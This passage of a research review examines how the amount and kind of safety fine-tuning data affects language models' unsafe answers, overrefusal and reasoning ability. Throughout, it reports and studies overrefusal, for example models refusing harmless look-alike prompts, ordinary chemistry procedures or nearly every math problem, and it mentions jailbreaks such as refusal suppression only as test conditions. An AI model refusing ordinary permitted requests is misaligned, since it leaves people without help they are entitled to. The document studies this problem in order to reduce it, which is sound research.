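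Meta tested far larger amounts, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples to a fixed set of 900,000 helpfulness samples. It fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 model on each mix for two epochs. At the largest amount, safety data made up 10% of the mix, close to the 9.1% in Bianchi and colleagues' largest run, but there were 50 times as many safety samples. Meta scored the answers for safety and helpfulness with two reward models it had trained on human preferences. The average safety score rose considerably with the amount of safety data, and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about constant, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

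They then counted false refusals on two sets of prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate ranged from 0.006% to 0.05%, or one to eight refusals among about 16,000 prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack" (a sweet), it ranged from 15% to 27%. Both rates increased with the share of safety data. The increase on the borderline set was about 25 prompts, roughly three times its standard error. A handful of refusals among 16,000 prompts cannot move the average helpfulness score, so that score can stay flat while overrefusal rises.

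In the published answers, the model began refusing different prompts at different doses. When asked for insulting jokes for a comedy roast, it supplied them at 1% and 10% of the safety data. At 25% it opened with a refusal and then offered milder jokes, and at 50% it offered none. Another prompt was a role-play in which the model was a woman with strong opinions about pizza and was invited out for a slice. It played along at every dose up to 50% and declined at 100%. Each prompt seems to have its own threshold, as each patient does in a drug trial with a yes/no outcome. If so, the slope of an overrefusal curve depends on how widely the test prompts' thresholds are spread, and a set of prompts with high thresholds will show no overrefusal until the dose is large.

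### Random samples against full datasets

In a newer comparison, Li and colleagues trained on 2,400 random examples from each of three datasets and compared the results with training on the whole dataset. TRIDENT-Edge (19,000 examples) and TRIDENT-Core (26,000) contain only harmful requests with safe answers. WildJailbreak (262,000) also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers.

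Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the Llama 3.1 8B model with no earlier safety training that they also used in their smaller sweep. Every run used full fine-tuning, a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 32 and two epochs, so runs on the full datasets also took many more steps. They summarize safety as recall, 100% minus the average unsafe rate on six sets of harmful prompts, and overrefusal as precision, 100% minus the average overrefusal rate on five sets of harmless prompts. The table converts these back into unsafe and overrefusal rates.

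| Model | Dataset | Examples | Steps (our calculation) | Average unsafe rate | Average overrefusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 150 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama | TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | about 1,190 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama | TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 150 | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama | TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | about 1,630 | 2.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama | WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 150 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
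| Llama | WildJailbreak | 262,000 | about 16,400 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 150 | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen | TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | about 1,190 | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| Qwen | TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 150 | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen | TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | about 1,630 | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen | WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 150 | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen | WildJailbreak | 262,000 | about 16,400 | 10.1% | 28.5% |

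On Llama, using eight times as much TRIDENT-Edge data raised recall only from 97.74% to 98.03% and precision only from 47.95% to 50.84%. Refusals and overrefusal had both apparently levelled off by 2,400 examples. Overrefusal levelled off at a high rate, though on prompts designed to provoke refusals.

Qwen's results had not quite leveled off with the same dataset. The larger dose cut its unsafe rate from 5.1% to 2.8% and raised overrefusal by five points. On the 250 harmless XSTest prompts alone, overrefusal rose from 33.6% to 41.2%, a difference of 1.8 standard errors. Li and colleagues again give only one result for each combination.

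With WildJailbreak, by contrast, training Llama on the full dataset lowered both the unsafe rate and overrefusal. The fall in the unsafe rate came mostly from jailbreak prompts. On one set of these, the rate dropped from 33.1% to 14.9%, while on the plain harmful questions from the same benchmark it dropped only from 5.9% to 5.7%. On Qwen, overrefusal fell but the unsafe rate did not. Overrefusal can fall as this dataset grows because the larger dataset contains more harmless look-alikes as well as more harmful requests. However, training on the full dataset also took a hundred times as many steps, and the design can't separate the benefit of the extra steps from that of the extra look-alikes.

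The effect of a dose also depends on which dataset the examples come from, not just how many there are. With the same number of steps and learning rate, Llama had an unsafe rate of 2.3% after training on 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge and 17.7% after training on 2,400 from WildJailbreak. Training on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples still left the rate at 10.8%. This may be partly because some WildJailbreak examples have helpful answers, so a sample of the same size contains fewer refusals.

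### From 100 to 63,094 preference pairs

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports the widest recent sweep, which used a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before training. Guan and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16, a learning rate of 0.00005, two epochs and batches of 256.

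They drew the pairs from the original dataset of 63,094 and from a filtered subset of 5,406, each with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer. They measured the unsafe rate by giving the model harmful StrongREJECT questions along with a jailbreak called refusal suppression, which tells a model not to use the usual refusal phrases. The zero-dose row in the table comes from their main experiment.

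| Pairs | Updates (our calculation) | Unsafe rate, original pairs | Unsafe rate, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 100 | about 2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | about 2 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | about 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | about 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | about 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 | about 40 | 25.0% | – |
| 5,406 | about 42 | – | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | about 78 | 19.8% | – |
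| 20,000 | about 156 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | about 313 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | about 493 | 9.9% | – |

With the original pairs, each doubling between 5,000 and 40,000 pairs lowered the unsafe rate by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, and the rate was still falling at the largest dose. The dose that produces half the full effect (the ED50) therefore depends on how low the rate would eventually go, which has not been measured. Interpolating between the measured doses puts the ED50 near 16,000 pairs if the rate would eventually reach zero, and near 10,000 if it would stop at 5%. With about 310 test prompts per dose, sampling error alone could shift the 16,000 estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

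Guan and colleagues warn that larger subsets also meant more optimization steps, so their sweep measures scaling under a fixed recipe, not the effect of data quantity alone. Training on 100 or 200 pairs involved about two updates, which can hardly change a model whatever the pairs contain, so the flat start of the curve is little evidence of how many examples a model needs. Another method in the same paper trains a small separate network that shifts the model's internal activity as it answers. With 200 filtered pairs, ten epochs and batches of four to eight, it had about 250 to 500 updates, and the unsafe rate fell to 27.4%. Because the methods also differ in other ways, this comparison only suggests that the extra updates made the difference.

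Filtering reduced the number of pairs needed to halve the initial unsafe rate about tenfold, from about 16,000 to about 1,500, by interpolation. The filtered pairs make up 8.6% of the original set, so a random draw of 16,000 original pairs would contain about 1,370 of them. That is close to 1,500, as expected if the filtered pairs accounted for most of the reduction. But training on all 63,094 pairs, including the 5,406 filtered ones, left an unsafe rate of 9.9%, while training on the filtered pairs alone lowered it to 0.3% with a twelfth of the updates. The remaining pairs may have diluted the training signal or counteracted it.

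Guan and colleagues measured overrefusal only at single doses, not across the sweep. With the 5,406 filtered pairs, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 47.6% to 69.2% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 3.2% to 5.2% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fell from 10.8% to 8.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the full original set gave nearly the same overrefusal, 9.2%, but an unsafe rate of 12.5%, compared with zero for the filtered pairs. These results don't show whether the 22-point rise on the smallest model came early in the sweep or near its end.

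The late plateau is consistent with the early one in Bianchi and colleagues' work. They started with models that had no safety training and tested them on plain harmful requests. The sweep started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests (its unsafe rate was 6.1%), and measured how well further training protected it against a jailbreak. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse at all, while resistance to jailbreaks keeps improving with thousands more.

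### Overrefusal after safety has levelled off

In both sweeps from 2023, overrefusal rose with the amount of safety data. In Bianchi and colleagues' sweep, it was still rising after the model had gained most of the safety benefit. Li and colleagues, however, found no trend in Llama's overrefusal between 600 and 1,800 examples, and little change between 2,400 and 19,000.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, also found that safety plateaued early as the amount of data grew. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Liang and colleagues alternated between retraining only the experts that successful jailbreaks activated unusually often and adjusting the router. In most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available jailbreak samples gave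 about the same safety as training on the full set, with no systematic increase in overrefusal. Results fluctuated more for jailbreaks based on persuasion.

The doses in that test were probably small in absolute terms. Liang and colleagues took the training requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and held out 100 for testing. If each of the remaining 420 supplied one sample per type of jailbreak, a quarter to a half of the data would be about 105 to 210 samples. The choice of which weights to train mattered far more than the amount of data. Before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 5% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The targeted method raised overrefusal to between 9% and 16% when they trained against a single type of jailbreak, while full fine-tuning raised it to between 50% and 97%.

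Adding training data can also reduce overrefusal on some requests while increasing it on others. *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model that works with both text and molecular structures. The 3,052 training samples included harmful requests with refusals, legitimate questions about hazardous molecules, and ordinary chemistry tasks. As the number of samples increased, the unsafe rate levelled off at around 2,000 samples. Refusals of legitimate questions about hazardous molecules declined, while refusals of ordinary requests for experimental procedures increased. After training on the full set, the model refused 1% of the legitimate questions about hazardous molecules, down from 2% without a molecular structure in the input and 5% with one, so a test containing only these questions would have shown an improvement. But refusals of the ordinary requests rose from zero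 to 15.6% without a structure and 10.7% with one.

A difference in design might explain part of the disagreement. In both 2023 sweeps, adding safety data raised its share of the mix, and overrefusal rose with it. Li and colleagues trained on safety data alone in their TRIDENT runs, so the share was always 100% and a larger dataset mainly meant more variety and more steps. This would mean that overrefusal depends more on the balance between refusals and helpful answers than on the number of safety examples. The five-point rise on Qwen with TRIDENT-Edge suggests this explanation is incomplete, as do the growing refusals of ordinary requests in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the mix presumably kept roughly the same proportions. Other sweeps don't resolve the question because they report only comparisons between datasets. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, compares three styles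 of answer at 256 to 2,048 examples. A direct test would replace ordinary instructions with safety examples while keeping the total number of examples and steps fixed, then repeat the sweep with the share fixed and the total growing.

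## Overrefusal and how harmless look-alikes reduce it

Researchers have traced overrefusal to the wording of the harmful requests in the training data, to the way each weight update also changes responses to similar prompts, and to how alike the refusals are. A common remedy is to add training examples that pair harmless look-alikes with helpful answers.

### Harmless wording in harmful requests

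Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, including the harmless phrases "create a video" and "Can you help me". They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

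To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for how to open the cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then rephrased each one at three levels, moving further from the original each time. At level 3, the request no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and was about obtaining documents from an office.

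The table shows how often two models refused these harmless prompts before and after safety fine-tuning. In these runs, the training objective gave harmful examples a weight of 0.2 and harmless ones 0.8. The Llama 3 model was a version altered to refuse very little.

| Test prompts | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
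| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The models refused less often as the wording moved away from the training requests, which the trigger explanation predicts. Some of this pattern existed before training, at least in Llama 2. Its refusal rate rose by about 45 percentage points on the closest prompts and 29 on the most distant ones, a smaller gap than the one between the final rates. Llama 3 still refused 45% of the level 3 prompts, so close wording can't be the whole explanation.

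Xue and colleagues also compared the internal activity that different prompts produced in Llama 2. Ordinary user questions that the model refused produced activity closer to that of the triggers than the questions it answered did.

### How an update spreads to similar prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains overrefusal through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions for another. For a training prompt x with answer y, and some other prompt x′, one training step changes the prediction by approximately

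Δ log P(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate and G is the error signal from the training example. K measures how much the outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. If K is large, training the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′. The analysis covers only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether a refusal follows.

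The experiments used Bianchi and colleagues' design, with 1,000 safety examples. K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, measured on 25 prompts of each type, stayed high throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore did not teach the model to separate the two types, and refusals of both rose together.

Refusals also became more likely for prompts that don't look harmful. In the early and middle parts of training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms. That figure is for a single prompt, but the average refusal probability over 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply. A model that always picks its most probable answer would still answer a prompt it has a 10% probability of refusing, so counting refusals would miss this change.

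Look-alikes in the training data don't automatically solve the problem. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examine why a model can keep refusing a look-alike even when training pairs it with a helpful answer. They define a refusal margin for a look-alike x,

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

Let g_h be the average gradient from the harmful examples, g_r the gradient from pairing the look-alike with a refusal, and g_a the gradient from pairing it with the helpful answer. One small step on the harmful examples changes the margin by

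Δm ≈ η · (g_r − g_a) · g_h

The margin grows if the harmful gradient overlaps more with g_r than with g_a. Chen and colleagues found this greater overlap with g_r in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also found that gradients from different harmful examples were similar and concentrated in a few directions, so they add up over a batch. Gradients from look-alikes with helpful answers were more scattered and partly cancelled each other out.

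*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tested whether similarity between a model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes causes overrefusal, by adding a training stage before safety fine-tuning that pushes those representations apart. Overrefusal on the harder OR-Bench subset fell from 66% to 29% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 41% to 15% on Llama 3 8B, while the share of safe answers to harmful prompts dropped by only one or two percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the added stage also gave the models more training on look-alikes, which may explain part of the improvement.

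### Repetitive refusals

Another explanation concerns the answers. Safety datasets repeat phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" thousands of times. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured this repetition in two ways. Token entropy is

H₁ = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where p(w) is the share of all tokens that are token w. It was about 9.18 for safety data and 12.05 for general instruction data. If the logarithm is to base 2, these values correspond to about 580 and 4,200 equally common tokens. The other measure is the share of two-token sequences that are distinct, which was 4.8% for safety data and 20.5% for general data.

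These safety figures come from WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three safety datasets. The other two had entropies of 10.05 and 11.11, and distinct shares of 10.3% and 15.2%. All three were more repetitive than the general data, but the usual gap is smaller than the one for WildJailbreak.

Liu and colleagues then ran the first half of the test proposed at the end of the previous section. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples in each run and varied the share of safety data. The reported false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% at a share of 10%, 84% at 40% and 97% at 100%, with a small dip between shares of 50% and 70%. The 63% is puzzling, because a model trained without safety data should rarely refuse harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues describe the measure as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", so it may not be an ordinary refusal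 rate, and the rise is more informative than the level.

A higher share of safety data means not only more repetitive answers but also more harmful requests and fewer helpful answers, so the rise does not show that repetition is the cause.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap a good deal. Shared harmless wording makes prompts similar, repeated refusals make answers similar, and either similarity makes the gradients point the same way. Learning dynamics describes how refusals spread in both cases. It is still unclear how much of the effect comes from the requests and how much from the refusals.

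Keeping the requests fixed and changing only the refusals can test whether repetition in the refusals contributes to overrefusal. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Think Before Refusal* by putting a short rationale before each refusal, which raised Llama-2-70B's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 64% to 96%. Triggers alone can't explain this gain, since the requests still contained the same harmless wording. But a rationale also tells the model what is wrong with a request. *Refuse without Refusal* varies the structure of the answers while holding both requests and rationales fixed. A cleaner test of repetition would rephrase flat refusals in many ways without adding reasons.

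The reverse experiment would keep the refusals identical and take all harmful requests from one subject, such as chemistry. If triggers matter most, the model should mainly start refusing harmless chemistry questions. If repetition matters most, refusals should rise about equally across subjects.

Existing results suggest both specific and general effects. The drop in refusals from the closest prompts to level 3 fits the trigger explanation. But when Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on harmful requests plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, it refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, which share little wording with harmful requests. The model may have learned to refuse anything that did not resemble an Alpaca instruction, because style alone was enough to distinguish the harmful requests from the Alpaca instructions in its training data.

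### Look-alikes as an antagonist

In safety fine-tuning, harmless look-alikes with helpful answers counteract overrefusal, much as an antagonist in pharmacology counteracts the effect of another substance. Ideally, they would remove overrefusal without changing how often the model refuses harmful requests.

Li and colleagues built their look-alikes with several language models. A generator rewrites a mild prompt to make it sound riskier, a safety classifier checks whether it looks harmful, and a judge decides whether it is in fact harmless. The generator tries again unless the prompt both looks harmful and is harmless. One example is a question about how to clean up spilled alcohol in a bar without anyone noticing. Another model writes the answers, which help with the harmless part of a request and decline or warn about any risky part. An annotator judged 91% of 200 sampled prompts suitable.

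To choose the proportions, Li and colleagues combined three amounts of safety data with five amounts of look-alikes, using the same model and settings as their sweep of safety data alone. Each cell gives the unsafe rate followed by the overrefusal rate. The zero-look-alike column comes from the earlier sweep.

| Safety examples | 0 look-alikes | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
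| 1,000 | 1.00% / 13.0% | 1.90% / 3.2% | 1.95% / 2.0% | 1.55% / 2.2% | 1.60% / 1.2% | 1.50% / 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% / 12.0% | 1.45% / 4.0% | 1.45% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 1.4% | 1.20% / 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% / 12.2% | 1.15% / 5.0% | 1.10% / 2.4% | 1.10% / 4.2% | 1.10% / 2.0% | 1.05% / 1.6% |

With 1,200 safety examples, adding 600 look-alikes cut overrefusal from 12.0% to 4.0% of 500 prompts (60 refusals to 20). This drop is almost five times its standard error. Doubling the look-alikes to 1,200 cut overrefusal to 1.4% (seven refusals).

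The unsafe rate rose from 0.85% (17 harmful answers out of 2,000) to 1.45% (29) with 600 look-alikes and to 1.10% (22) with 1,200. Neither increase is clear by itself, but all 15 mixtures had a higher unsafe rate than the same amount of safety data alone. Across the three rows combined, harmful answers rose from 53 to 90 out of 6,000 with 600 look-alikes, an increase of about three standard errors. The loss of safety is therefore probably real, though small on this test.

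The antagonist has a half-effect dose of its own. If overrefusal follows an Emax curve with h = 1 and falls from 12% towards zero, then

ED50 = D · E / (12 − E)

where D is the number of look-alikes and E is the overrefusal rate in percent. For 600 look-alikes this gives 600 × 4/8 = 300. By our calculation, the five mixtures with 1,200 safety examples give values from about 160 to 300, all below the smallest amount tested, as in the sweep of safety data. Training also lasted longer as the look-alikes increased, from 300 steps with none to 600 steps with 1,200.

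Overrefusal is probably higher on other harmless prompts than these rates suggest. The test prompts went through the same rewriting process as the training look-alikes, so the two sets share a style. The Llama model trained on the final dataset (1,200 of each) averaged 27.7% overrefusal on five outside tests, with large differences between tests. That run also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the change of test does not account for the whole gap.

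### Replacing safety examples with look-alikes

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues kept the total at 2,400 examples and changed only which examples they used. They report recall and precision, which we convert into average unsafe and overrefusal rates on the outside tests.

| Training data | Recall | Precision | Unsafe rate | Overrefusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety examples | 97.91 | 43.52 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
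| 1,200 of each | 95.62 | 72.27 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 look-alikes | 72.60 | 81.89 | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The tradeoff between overrefusal and the unsafe rate is far from linear. Replacing half of the safety examples with look-alikes produced 75% of the reduction in overrefusal that replacing all of them did, but only 9% of the increase in the unsafe rate. All three runs had the same number of examples and steps, so longer training can't explain the difference. Training on look-alikes alone still left overrefusal at 18%, perhaps because many of the answers in those examples decline part of the request.

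The loss of safety was larger on another model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The mixed dataset produced an average unsafe rate of 9.7% and overrefusal of 15.9%, compared with 5.1% and 35.4% for 2,400 random safety examples from TRIDENT-Edge. On one set of plain harmful questions, the unsafe rate was 16.3% with the mixed dataset and 3.9% with the random examples. The mixed dataset has only half as many harmful requests, which may partly explain its higher unsafe rates.

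*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* avoids that complication by keeping all the harmful prompts and adding an equal number of harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks. On the 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of such harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from 32–36% to 14–17%. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest harmful prompts, and from 3.1% to 7.9% with random ones. Adding harmless prompts again reduced overrefusal by many more percentage points than it raised jailbreak success, but the model still refused many harmless prompts.

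Too few look-alikes may do little to reduce overrefusal. One comparison in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added the 250 harmless XSTest prompts to 21,000 other training examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused 25% of those same prompts, compared with 27% when trained without them. The larger Qwen2.5-7B improved more, from 34% to 26%. The training data had four harmful requests for every look-alike, so the refusals may have outweighed the helpful answers.

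### How closely look-alikes should match

If the trigger explanation is right, look-alikes should work best when they share the harmless wording of the harmful requests in the same dataset. Xue and colleagues tested this by training on 248 prompts made by removing the harmful part of training requests, and compared the result with the run that used about 22,000 Alpaca instructions. Llama 3 refused 21% of ordinary user questions after training with the matched prompts and 57% after training with Alpaca. For mathematics problems, the refusal rates were 1% and 96%. In one test of harmful requests, the model answered 8.0% after training with the matched prompts and 1.4% after training with Alpaca, compared with 86% before any safety fine-tuning.

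A model that refuses nearly every mathematics problem is an unusually bad baseline. Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety data with a similar number of ordinary instructions and saw nothing so extreme. The recipe with Alpaca probably gave the refusals weight far out of proportion to their number, which exaggerates the advantage of the matched prompts. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keywords, so an answer that opens with an apology and then helps would count as a refusal.

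A comparison between sets of matched prompts is more convincing. With prompts further from the harmful originals, refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 55% at level 2 and 60% at level 3, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. Closer look-alikes therefore reduce overrefusal more, but they also weaken more of the wanted refusals.

### Adding general data instead

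Ordinary instructions can also dilute the refusals. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. When they at least tripled the harmful data in an early version but kept general data at 200 examples, overrefusal reached 50%. They then ran a controlled scan that increased general data from 10% to 60% of the mix while keeping 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers in every run.

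Overrefusal fell from 32.4% at a share of 10% to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Safety was 100% up to a share of 30% and varied between 87.5% and 93.8% at higher shares. We calculate that refusals made up about 76% of the mix at the start of the scan and 34% at the end.

The tests used only 34 harmless prompts and 16 harmful ones. The three overrefusal rates correspond to 11, 2 and 4 refusals. The fall from 11 to 2 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01 if we treat the results as independent), but the later rise is only two prompts. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could be noise, and they trained only one model at each share. These data are weak evidence against a curve that levels off.

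The scan helps show whether overrefusal depends on the number of refusals or their share. The number stayed at 1,539 while the share fell by more than half, and overrefusal fell too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the total stayed fixed and overrefusal rose with the share. Both results suggest that balance matters, although the Manacá runs with more general data also trained for longer.

### Changing the answer instead of the mix

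Look-alikes teach a model which requests to refuse, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training changes how it should respond to a risky one. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound when the request sounded neutral, but refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, withheld the details in the neutral case but suggested safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

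The training starts with supervised examples in which the model reasons about a written safety policy, then answers harmless requests fully, gives general guidance where the policy restricts details, and otherwise declines with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward described earlier, helpfulness multiplied by safety, where useful alternatives count as helpful along with direct answers. With invented scores, a dangerous full answer might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

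OpenAI compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. The two were otherwise matched and had the same amount of safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the refusal-trained model's on benign and dual-use prompts, and more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

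GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method. Both models in that pair received the same amount of safety training, so the improvement came from changing the training target and did not require a lower dose. The size of the effect on overrefusal is harder to judge, because a helpfulness score averaged over safe answers is not a refusal rate and the largest gains were on malicious prompts.

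## Capability loss: the safety tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the size of the safety tax as

tax = max(0, score before − score after)

A model whose score rises after safety fine-tuning has a safety tax of zero. The tax depends on which scores go into the formula. If a model gains ten points in mathematics and loses ten in programming, its tax is zero when calculated from the average of the two tests and ten points when calculated from programming alone.

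*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the safety tax to the "alignment tax" that Askell and others studied in 2021, the possibility that an aligned model is weaker than the raw model it came from. The newer term mostly refers to this effect in reasoning models, which developers first train to think at length and then train to refuse.

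### One thousand examples on three reasoning models

Huang and colleagues applied their recipe of 1,000 safety examples and five epochs to s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran full fine-tuning separately on DirectRefusal and on a sample of SafeChain. The reasoning in DirectRefusal is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", while the reasoning in SafeChain weighs the request over several paragraphs before declining it. The table gives percentages. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems.

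| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three tests than the Qwen model was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the scores much less and cut harmful answers by about half.

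By our rough calculation, the model loses 0.52 points of reasoning per point of harm removed with DirectRefusal (30.9/59.6) and 0.24 with SafeChain (7.1/29.6). The SafeChain figure depends partly on just three AIME problems. They account for the fall from 40% to 30% on AIME, which makes up a third of the reasoning average and so contributes 3.3 of the 7.1 points lost.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more reasoning models built on Qwen, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B. We calculated the last column.

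| Model | Dataset | GPQA | Unsafe rate | GPQA points lost per point of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.4 → 0.8 | 0.39 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 60.4 → 30.8 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7 → 6.3 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.5 | 50.7 → 42.1 | 0.12 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.8 | 29.5 → 1.2 | 0.52 |
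| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 29.5 → 30.5 | none removed |

With LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points without making the model any safer. (The one-point rise in the unsafe rate is within sampling error.)

The losses from DirectRefusal are too large to be chance, but those from SafeChain are less certain. The scores are consistent with a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. On a test that size, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about five percentage points if we treat the runs as independent. The three SafeChain losses are 14, 2 and 16 questions, or 1.4, 0.2 and 1.6 standard errors. The pooled loss is 1.9 standard errors.

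These experiments can't show how the safety tax grows with the dose, because each dataset was tested at only one dose above zero. The figure of 0.52 is the slope of a straight line between the start and end of training, and the actual path may be curved. DirectRefusal's unsafe rate of 0.8% is close to zero, so a smaller dose might have removed nearly as much harm with much less loss of reasoning. Most of the reasoning loss may also have come in the first few steps. The two doses were unequal even though both datasets had 1,000 examples, because SafeChain's longer answers made training take 1.47 times as long.

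### The dispute over SafeChain

Huang and colleagues said their result contradicted *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset and reported that training on it preserved reasoning and sometimes improved it. To build the dataset, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak and had R1-70B, a DeepSeek reasoning model, answer each one five times. They kept a request only if a safety classifier rated all five answers safe, then picked one of those answers at random. Of the 40,000 remaining examples, 22,112 are harmless requests with helpful answers.

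They trained two smaller DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on the whole dataset. For comparison, they also trained both on the same 40,000 requests paired with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older model that doesn't write long chains of thought. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and the three tests after AIME cover programming. We converted the published safety scores into unsafe rates.

| Test | R1-7B | + SafeChain | + GPT-3.5 answers | R1-8B | + SafeChain | + GPT-3.5 answers |
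|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
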